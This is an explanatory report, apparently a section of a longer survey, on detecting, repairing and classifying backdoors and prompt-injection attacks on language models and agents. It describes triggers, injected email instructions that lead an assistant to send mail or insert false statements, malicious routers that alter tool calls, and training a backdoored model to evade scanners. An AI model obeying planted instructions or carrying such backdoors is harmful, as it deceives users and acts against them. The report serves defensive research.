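BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Reese and colleagues list the same score for a team from the research institute SRI, but they still describe large language models as an unsolved problem. BAIT can miss backdoors whose target has no single fixed wording. An attacker who knows how BAIT works can also train a model to score below its threshold, though this somewhat reduces the model's ordinary quality.

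### Scanners from 2026

Scanners that look for repeated text have particular trouble with code, because harmless programs repeat the same phrases and an attacker's security flaw can appear with different variable names each time. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, gave BAIT the first token of the target in 84 poisoned code models, and it recovered the target in only 42.9% of them. Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated code and then has a language model check any recurring structure for a flaw. On 117 models, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models found, was about 0.98. But the tester has to supply suitable prompts and name the types of flaw to look for, so CodeScan won't find other types.

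Other scanners try to extract poisoned training data from a model. Microsoft's scanner samples text from the model, looks for recurring fragments and tests them as triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

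That approach depends on the trigger appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it.

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, look for backdoors using only the text of a model's replies. They give the model an ordinary prompt, then feed each reply back as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifts towards the fine-tuning data. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models and found backdoors in five. Repeating the starting prompt instead of feeding back replies worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

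A single starting prompt exposed a backdoor 19.2% of the time, but no prompt worked on one of the six models. Trying 20 prompts would find a backdoor about 99% of the time only if every model were equally easy to expose. The backdoors produced openly malicious strings, and a false sentence that looks ordinary would be much harder to recognise.

A tester who has the weights may be able to test for a backdoor without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights that ranked part of the trigger first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models each had under 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the ranking became unreliable when the training penalised the traces that the method relies on. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis generally works much less well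 on large, complex models.

In *ToxScreen*, the largest of these test collections, with about 800 backdoored models, the results depended on what the tester already knew. Testing a list of candidate triggers found the right one wherever the backdoor worked well, but the list included the real trigger along with about 24,000 random tokens. Three methods that had to construct the trigger themselves never succeeded. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor less likely, but how much less depends on whether the scanner can find that kind of backdoor.

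### Repairing a backdoored model

Repair changes the model's weights, so someone who can only use the model through an API can't do it. The simplest method is further training on clean data, which had very uneven results in the experiments described earlier. Another is fine-pruning, which *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes as removing the neurons that clean inputs barely activate and then fine-tuning the rest. The reasoning is that a backdoor may use parts of the network that ordinary requests don't.

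*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of clean fine-tuning and pruning against a backdoor in a connector, the component that passes images and other media to a language model. More than 80% of attacks still worked after 20 passes of clean fine-tuning. Pruning 20% of the connector left at least 98% of attacks working and slightly reduced the connector's usefulness. Heavier pruning weakened the backdoor further but clearly reduced ordinary performance. Results may differ for a backdoor in the language model itself.

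Newer methods try to change only the weights responsible for the backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, which compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what a backdoor typically adds to the weights, then suppresses whatever matches in the suspect model. In the paper's tests, it did better than six other methods and did little harm to models without a backdoor, which is important because developers will often be unsure whether a model needs repair. *Lethe* (2025) instead dilutes the backdoor by merging the model with one trained on clean data.

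Repairs are hard to verify. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful replies in backdoored models, so testing only the known trigger isn't enough. Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved scientific problem. For most organisations, replacing a suspect model with one from a better-documented source is probably safer than repairing it.

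### Training a model to separate instructions from data

A model without a backdoor can still follow an instruction in a stranger's email. StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the model separate sections for instructions and data. Reserved tokens mark the boundary, and the software deletes any copies of them from the data so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. The researchers fine-tune the model on examples, some with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct response follows only the real instruction.

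Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input, one that obeys the planted instruction and one that ignores it. Training makes the second response more likely relative to the first, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to write. SecAlign's developers reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks stronger than those used in training.

The defences performed worse than those figures when attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Developers report much lower rates for commercial models in 2026, which suggests that resistance has improved, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

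This kind of training barely increases the cost of each request, but it works only if the caller puts outside text in the part of the input meant for it. If the email assistant's developer pastes emails into the user's message, no boundary separates them from the user's instructions.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that some injections will work and limits what they can change. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send Dana a summary of the two latest emails:

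1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the emails, writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Dana.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks fixed rules before every tool call.

An instruction injected into an email can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, even if the second model follows it.

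This design makes the system less flexible, because the planning model can't plan for a request such as "Do what Dana asks in her last email" without reading that email. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6. The model completed an average of 87.2% of tasks without a defence or an attack, but 37.9% with CaMeL, and none of the travel tasks. These experiments tested defences against a malicious router, so the attack may account for part of the difference.

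Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally choose each step after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have the planner write out every possible branch of the plan before the agent sees anything. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A misleading screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, so the system needed further safeguards.

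### Signed replies

None of these defences prevents a router from replacing the reply after the model has written it. With the scheme that Luo and colleagues propose, sign-c, the provider attaches a digital signature to each tool call, and a small program on the caller's machine checks it before the agent acts. The provider signs

b = (s, t, H(q), H(c))

where s identifies the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and c is the tool call. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Including s and t prevents a router from reusing an old signed command, and including q ties the tool call to the request that produced it. The caller's program signs the request as well, so the router can't secretly alter the prompt either.

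Honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would invalidate a signature on the exact reply. Sign-c therefore puts the tool's name, its arguments and a few related fields into a standard form before computing H. The caller's program must also be configured in advance to require signed replies, because otherwise a router could remove the signature.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and none of 694 genuine replies. It added about 3 milliseconds to requests that typically took nearly 18 seconds. The tests did not cover routers that reassemble streamed replies or convert them between providers' formats. The researchers also ran the signing software on their own router instead of at a provider.

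The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, so a router could leave the call to send_email unchanged and put a false sentence in the summary that the user reads. A valid signature also shows only that the tool call came from the provider, so a call that a backdoor or an injection had forced would have a valid signature too.

### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues protect the whole reply without the provider's help. Their router, AEGIS, handles readable messages only inside an enclave, a part of a processor that isolates its contents even from the machine's owner. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code is running there. The caller's software sends nothing unless the attestation matches a version of the code that someone has inspected.

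The code in the enclave passes each message on unchanged and can send it only to addresses on a built-in list. The operator still manages accounts and billing outside the enclave but can't read or rewrite the messages. AEGIS blocked all four types of router attack that Xie and colleagues tested, including attacks that change tool calls only under certain conditions. A small request took about 6 milliseconds longer than without a router, and the enclave accounted for 2 of those. For a 4-megabyte request, the total delay was 183 milliseconds.

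The protection depends on people reading the code correctly. The code is only 851 lines long, which helps. But when the researchers planted ten faults in a test version, the coding agent Codex found eight, while Claude Code found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest, and their prototype protects only one router. If that router forwards requests to an ordinary reseller, the reseller can still alter the reply.

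### Limits on what a reply can do

Signatures and attested routers depend on someone else adopting them, but callers can protect themselves now by treating every reply as untrusted input, as they would a form filled in by a stranger. They have to check replies in their own code, where a router can't override the checks.

The most effective limit on the email assistant, and one of the simplest, is for the code to reject every call to send_email while the user is asking for summaries. This works because a summary never requires sending mail. If an injection forces the model to call send_email anyway, no email goes out.

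When the user types "Send that to Dana", the software can look up Dana's address in the contact list and reject any other destination. If the user names someone new, the software can ask for approval and show the exact address and message from the tool call. It shouldn't rely on the model's description, which may leave out the harmful part. Requests for approval should be rare, since people who see them constantly tend to click through them.

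The software can display summaries as plain text and refuse to load images from addresses the model wrote, which would have blocked the route that EchoLeak used. To decide which links to allow, the software needs a list of trusted sites. Allowing any link that appears in the user's mailbox would not work, because the attacker's email can contain the link. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, as the Salesforce case showed.

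Restricting permissions limits the damage when a check fails. An assistant that can read only one mailbox can't leak the company's customer records, and a coding agent in a sealed environment without passwords gives an attacker little to steal.

Fixed rules work best when the set of correct actions is small. Luo and colleagues used a router to insert security flaws into programs written by coding agents, then tested a filter on tool names and a set of policy rules. Neither flagged any of the altered replies, because the agent was using a permitted tool to write valid code. On one set of programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the inserted flaw. A caller who lets an agent edit software therefore needs a security review of the code as well as rules about tools.

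### False statements in a permitted reply

Suppose a hostile email makes the assistant write "Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday" in its summary. The reply contains no tool call, link or image, so it passes every check, and the user misses the meeting. A false phone number for the user's bank would also pass. If the user then asks the assistant to send the summary to Dana, the recipient and the action are legitimate, and the false statement goes out under the user's name.

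If a stranger lies in the email, an accurate summary would repeat the lie but attribute it to the sender, whereas a forced sentence can appear to be the assistant's own conclusion. The software can restore some of that attribution by showing which email each sentence came from, with the original text beside it. This doesn't stop the attack, but it helps the reader notice that the news about the meeting came from a stranger.

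If a fact will trigger an action, the caller can check it against a separate record. The bookkeeping program described earlier could compare the account number on an invoice with the one on file for that supplier, and ask a person to confirm any change by phone. Most sentences in a summary can't be checked this way because there is no separate record to compare them with.

### What each defence covers

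| Defence | Backdoors | Prompt injections | Altered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the model | Finds many, mainly those with fixed targets | No | No |
| Repairing the model | Weakens some, with no proof of removal | No | No |
| Run-time detection | Catches many, with false alarms | Catches many, with false alarms | Unreliable, since a router can fake the probabilities |
| Training to separate instructions from data | No | Makes them less likely to succeed | No |
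| Planning before reading outside text (CaMeL) | Limits those triggered by outside text | Stops new actions but not false text | No |
| Provider-signed replies | No | No | Protects tool calls but not ordinary text |
| Router in attested hardware | No | No | Protects the whole reply on that router |
| Caller's rules, permissions and approvals | Limit actions but not false text | Limit actions but not false text | Limit actions but not false text |

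## Whether backdoors and prompt injections are one threat or two

Run-time detection and limits on what a reply can do work against both backdoors and prompt injections, while model scanning and instruction training each address only one. So whether to treat them as one threat depends partly on the defender's goal. Pang and colleagues argue for a single category, but the classifications security teams commonly use separate them.

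### The argument for one category

The case for a single category has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both attacks aim to make the model write a text that the attacker fixed in advance.
2. The caller often can't tell which of the two has happened.
3. Both leave the same sign in the output, a run of tokens with unusually low uncertainty.
4. One defence that checks the output can therefore cover both.

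All four steps are in Pang and colleagues' paper, though they don't number them. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that harmless replies rarely show the same sign. That assumption is closer to true for news summaries than for mathematical reasoning or tool calls, so the argument is stronger for some products than for others.

### Attacks that fix no exact text

The first premise is true of targeted attacks by definition, but many backdoors and prompt injections are not targeted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by NIST, mentions poisoned coding assistants that suggest insecure code, which has no fixed wording. An injected instruction to praise a product doesn't fix the wording of the output either.

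Pang and colleagues could fairly reply that their category never included these attacks, but then it covers only some backdoors and some injections, and doesn't unite the two kinds. For a detector that looks for low uncertainty, a backdoor that prints a fixed link resembles an injection that prints the same link far more than it resembles a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into every program. A caller who adopts the category still needs another defence against the attacks it leaves out.

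### Finding out which attack happened

Suppose the email assistant ends a summary with a link to a fraudulent site. The cause could be a backdoor in the model, an instruction in one of the emails or a hostile system prompt, and the link would look the same in each case. The caller may not be able to read a system prompt that the provider adds.

The caller does have the emails, however, and can test one by removing it and sending the request again several times. If the link stops appearing, the email probably contained an instruction or a trigger. Reading the email may show which, because an instruction usually includes the target sequence, whereas a trigger can be an ordinary word unrelated to the link.

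Another test is to send the same prompt to a model from an unrelated developer. The second model may follow an instruction in the prompt, but it is unlikely to have the same backdoor. Pang and colleagues' results for CleanGen, the detector that compares a suspect model with a trusted one, suggest this could work. On Qwen models with the long apology as the target, CleanGen flagged every reply forced by a backdoor but only 3% to 73% of those forced by an injection.

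With a trusted Qwen model of only 1.5 billion parameters, CleanGen detected every backdoor but did poorly on prompt injections. Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small model's limited ability. A more likely explanation is that the trusted model also received the injected instruction, which raised the target's probability in both models. CleanGen flags too many harmless replies to make a good alarm, but it might still help identify the cause after another detector has flagged an attack.

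Neither test is conclusive, because the second model may resist the injection and two developers may have trained on the same poisoned data. Both tests also take time, so the caller usually doesn't know the cause when the software has to decide whether to act on a reply. The second premise therefore holds when it matters most for detection.

### Whether both attacks leave the same sign

With the long target, Pang and colleagues' detector missed more injections than backdoors. This could mean that the sign is weaker in injections, but the researchers didn't test both attacks on the same model. The backdoored models had 7 billion parameters, and the models that received injections had 13 or 14 billion.

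Those models behaved differently even without an attack. On the Alpaca dataset, the detector flagged 16% of harmless requests with the larger Llama model and about 10% with the smaller one, but 3% with the larger Qwen model and about 7% with the smaller one. The gap between the attacks also disappeared with the three-word target, where the detector caught 91.6% of backdoors and 93.0% of injections. These results don't show that either attack is consistently easier to detect.

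UniGuardian, the detector that masks words in the prompt, also did better on backdoors than on prompt injections, even when Lin and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama models of the same size with the same three datasets. However, the backdoors produced a fixed refusal, while the injected instruction called for a letter of apology with no set wording.

In one arithmetic test, a rule in the prompt made the model refuse questions containing "cf". UniGuardian detected this injection almost as well as it detected the backdoors, which suggests another explanation for its success. It may depend less on whether the attacker changed the weights or the prompt than on whether hiding a word or two stops the attack.

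A detector can be useful even if it catches one kind of attack more often than the other, but a single average can be misleading. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoors and a third of injections. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would catch about 64% of attacks. If 99% of real attacks were injections, which is plausible for an assistant that reads strangers' emails, it would catch only about 34%. Developers who build one detector for both attacks should report a separate rate for each, as Pang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues do.

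### Stopping a reply and removing the cause

Blocking a forced reply doesn't remove its cause. A backdoor can activate again for any user of the model until someone repairs or replaces the model. An injected email affects only requests that include it, so deleting the email ends the attack. If a caller mistakes a backdoor trigger in an email for an injected instruction and deletes the email, the poisoned model remains in use. Replacing the model doesn't remove an injected email, which the new model may also obey.

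The two attacks also need different prevention. Vassilev and colleagues explain that some training datasets are published as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy one of the domains and change its pages. To prevent this, the publisher can provide a hash of the original content, and developers can check their downloads against it. Hashes can't protect an email assistant from prompt injection, because nobody can publish a hash of an email that hasn't been written yet.

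The two attacks also differ in preparation and reach. A backdoor takes long preparation but can affect everyone who uses the model. A prompt injection sent by email takes little preparation, and the attacker can reword it after each failure, but it reaches only the assistants that read the email. A company that fine-tunes models on public data has more reason to worry about backdoors than one that uses a well-documented model to read strangers' emails. A risk assessment with a single entry for "targeted attacks" would hide this difference.

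Pang and colleagues answer these objections well by saying that their detector is meant to provide immediate protection, not a permanent repair. Most callers can't inspect a provider's training data or change its model, but they can check the model's output, and they need to do so before they know what caused it. This is the best reason for putting backdoors and prompt injections in a single category.

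Vassilev and colleagues also recommend designing applications to limit the harm from outputs that an attacker controls. Like detection, this defence covers both attacks. But it also works against altered replies and the model's own mistakes, which is a reason to group all of these under the much broader category of untrusted output, without singling out backdoors and injections.

The only reason to treat targeted attacks, whether backdoors or prompt injections, as a category of their own is that a detector can look for signs of a forced text. The category is therefore only as useful as the detector. It helps in deciding whether to let a reply through, but prevention, risk assessment and repair are easier if backdoors and injections are treated separately.

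### Prompt trigger attacks

Lin and colleagues propose a different grouping, prompt trigger attacks, which includes backdoors, prompt injections and adversarial perturbations. Adversarial perturbations are small changes to the input that cause a model to make a mistake. Lin and colleagues argue that all three attacks depend on something in the prompt, which they call a trigger. They use the word more broadly than usual, to include a whole injected instruction.

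Let x be an ordinary prompt, t the trigger, θ the model's weights and y the output the attacker wants. If f(x ⊕ t, θ) is the model's response to the prompt with the trigger added, the attacker tries to reduce the loss

ℒ(f(x ⊕ t, θ), y)

by changing θ, t or both. The attacker who plants a backdoor can choose almost any t and then train θ to respond to it. In an injection, θ stays as it is, and the attacker has to find a t that already works. The formula describes a common aim, but it also shows the difference that matters for repair, since one attacker changes the model and the other changes only the text.

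Under the definition, hiding the critical part of the trigger may also restore the ordinary reply, which is the behaviour UniGuardian checks for. A backdoor triggered by input length, like the one Wen and colleagues built, may therefore be hard for UniGuardian to detect. Replacing a few words with mask tokens barely changes the length, so the backdoor would probably stay active.

In the adversarial tests, Lin and colleagues added tags such as "#Disappointed" to film reviews, which made models classify positive reviews as negative. UniGuardian's auROC was 0.75 to 0.81 on these and similar changes. Probably not every such change is an attack, since a person might also judge a review differently if it ended by saying that the writer was disappointed.

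Pang and colleagues' category is narrower in one respect, because it requires a fixed output, while Lin and colleagues also include jailbreaks. Each team's grouping suits its detector. Pang and colleagues examine output probabilities and group attacks by their output, while Lin and colleagues change the prompt and group attacks by their dependence on it.

### How NIST and OWASP classify the attacks

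The NIST classification first groups attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants to damage. It lists both backdoors and prompt injections under integrity violations, in which a system fails at its intended task and produces output that serves the attacker. This partly supports treating them as one category. But the group also includes attacks without a fixed output, and both methods appear again under privacy, because an attacker can use either to obtain private information.

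It then separates attacks by what the attacker has to control:

- Control of training data allows data poisoning.
- Control of the model allows someone to change its weights.
- Query access allows a user to attack through their own prompts.
- Control of resources, such as web pages and documents, allows indirect prompt injection.

NIST also distinguishes attacks during training from attacks during use. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. The distinction therefore helps show who can prevent an attack. But the scheme has no obvious place for someone who supplies a hostile system prompt, because that person may control neither the weights nor the training data and may not be the user.

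NIST uses "targeted poisoning" to mean changing how a model responds to particular requests, whereas this report calls an attack targeted when the attacker chooses the output.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, also separates the two. Its 2025 list puts prompt injection first and covers backdoors under the fourth entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed first in 2026 and poisoning moved to fifth. Neither entry is limited to attacks that force a fixed output. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection even includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend.

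Separate entries make sense in a list for developers and security teams, who need to know what to fix. But the list also has entries for improper output handling and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it needs). Both cover the consequences of a forced output, whatever its cause. The 2026 edition links its risks to NIST's work and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems (OWASP, 2026). An organisation can therefore use one scheme to plan its defences and another to describe an incident.

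### Attacks that combine features of both

Some attacks look like a backdoor to the user even though the model's weights are unchanged. Others make the model behave as if the prompt contained an instruction when it doesn't. It helps to classify these attacks by where the condition that activates them is stored.

| Attack | Where the condition is stored | Who can inspect it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
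| Hidden rule in a customised chatbot | The chatbot's instructions | Its builder and the platform, but usually not its users | Deleting the rule or changing chatbot |
| System prompt that misinforms on chosen questions | The wording of the prompt | Anyone who downloads it, though the text may look harmless | Replacing the prompt |
| Virtual prompt injection | The model's weights | Someone with the weights can scan them but can't read the condition as text | Replacing the model, or possibly retraining it |
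| UniGuardian's arithmetic test | A rule in the prompt | Anyone who can read the full prompt | Deleting the rule |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the first case, the instruction backdoor, in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*. The attacker keeps the chatbot's instructions hidden, supposedly as a trade secret, so a company that connects the chatbot to its own software can't read them. In one set of tests, a hidden rule made the chatbot give a fixed refusal whenever the input contained "cf". On a translation task, the rule worked at least 99.5% of the time with all six models. On a summarising task, it worked every time with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, but only 28% to 63% of the time with three open models.

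The models are old, but newer ones may also obey such a rule because it comes from the chatbot's developer, whose instructions they should normally follow.

The platform that hosts the chatbot, however, can read the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check 198 real prompts sentence by sentence, it found every hidden rule they had added. It also wrongly flagged 5.8% of the clean prompts. At that rate, checking the 3 million customised chatbots that existed at the time would produce 174,000 false alarms.

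Users have weaker options. Zhang and colleagues tried putting an instruction before each input that told the model to ignore the special rule. In one test with GPT-3.5, this reduced the attack success rate only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Switching to another chatbot would be more reliable.

In the second case, the victim can read the prompt but may not recognise the attack. *SPECTRE* (Pham and Le, 2025) describes system prompts that an attacker uploads to a public marketplace. The prompts seem useful and work normally for most questions, but make the model answer a chosen question wrongly. On the chosen questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 52 out of 100 for accuracy with the malicious prompts and 99 with a hand-written prompt. On other questions, it scored 71 and 68 respectively. The test covered only ten chosen questions. Pham and Le estimate that each attack cost about $2 to create.

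Any wrong answer counted as a success in that test, so it was not a targeted attack in the strict sense. Another test came closer to one because the attacker chose which wrong answer to force. Most of the automated checks that Pham and Le tried failed to identify the malicious prompts. Pham and Le did not test whether people would notice anything suspicious.

The instruction in this case is also harder to call unauthorised, because the caller agreed to use the system prompt, though not to its hidden effect. Similarly, someone who downloads a backdoored model agrees to use the model but not to the backdoor. The attack arrives in a product the caller trusted, so checking where prompts come from is as important here as checking where models come from. Writing a new prompt from scratch removes the attack, but deleting one suspicious sentence may not.

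Virtual prompt injection is a backdoor, despite its name. Yan, Yadav and colleagues' method uses a trigger to make the model respond as if the prompt contained an additional instruction. That instruction never appears in the prompt, so searching the prompt would not reveal it. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how the attacker could poison part of a fine-tuning dataset and publish it for others to use. They also combined a backdoor with prompt injection and found that the combination defeated existing injection defences.

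The arithmetic test is the opposite case, since its rule has a trigger but is written in the prompt. Removing "cf" from a question prevents the refusal for that question, while deleting the rule prevents it for all of them. A backdoor works the same way, except that its rule is in the weights, where the caller can't delete it.

These cases show that the usual contrast between backdoors and injections mixes two separate questions. One is whether the attack needs a trigger, which affects how likely ordinary tests are to find it. The other is whether the attacker changed the weights or the text, which determines who can remove the attack. A developer who finds a forced output should therefore save the complete prompt, including any third-party instructions, and record the exact model version. Without both, the developer may be unable to tell whether the prompt or the model needs replacing.
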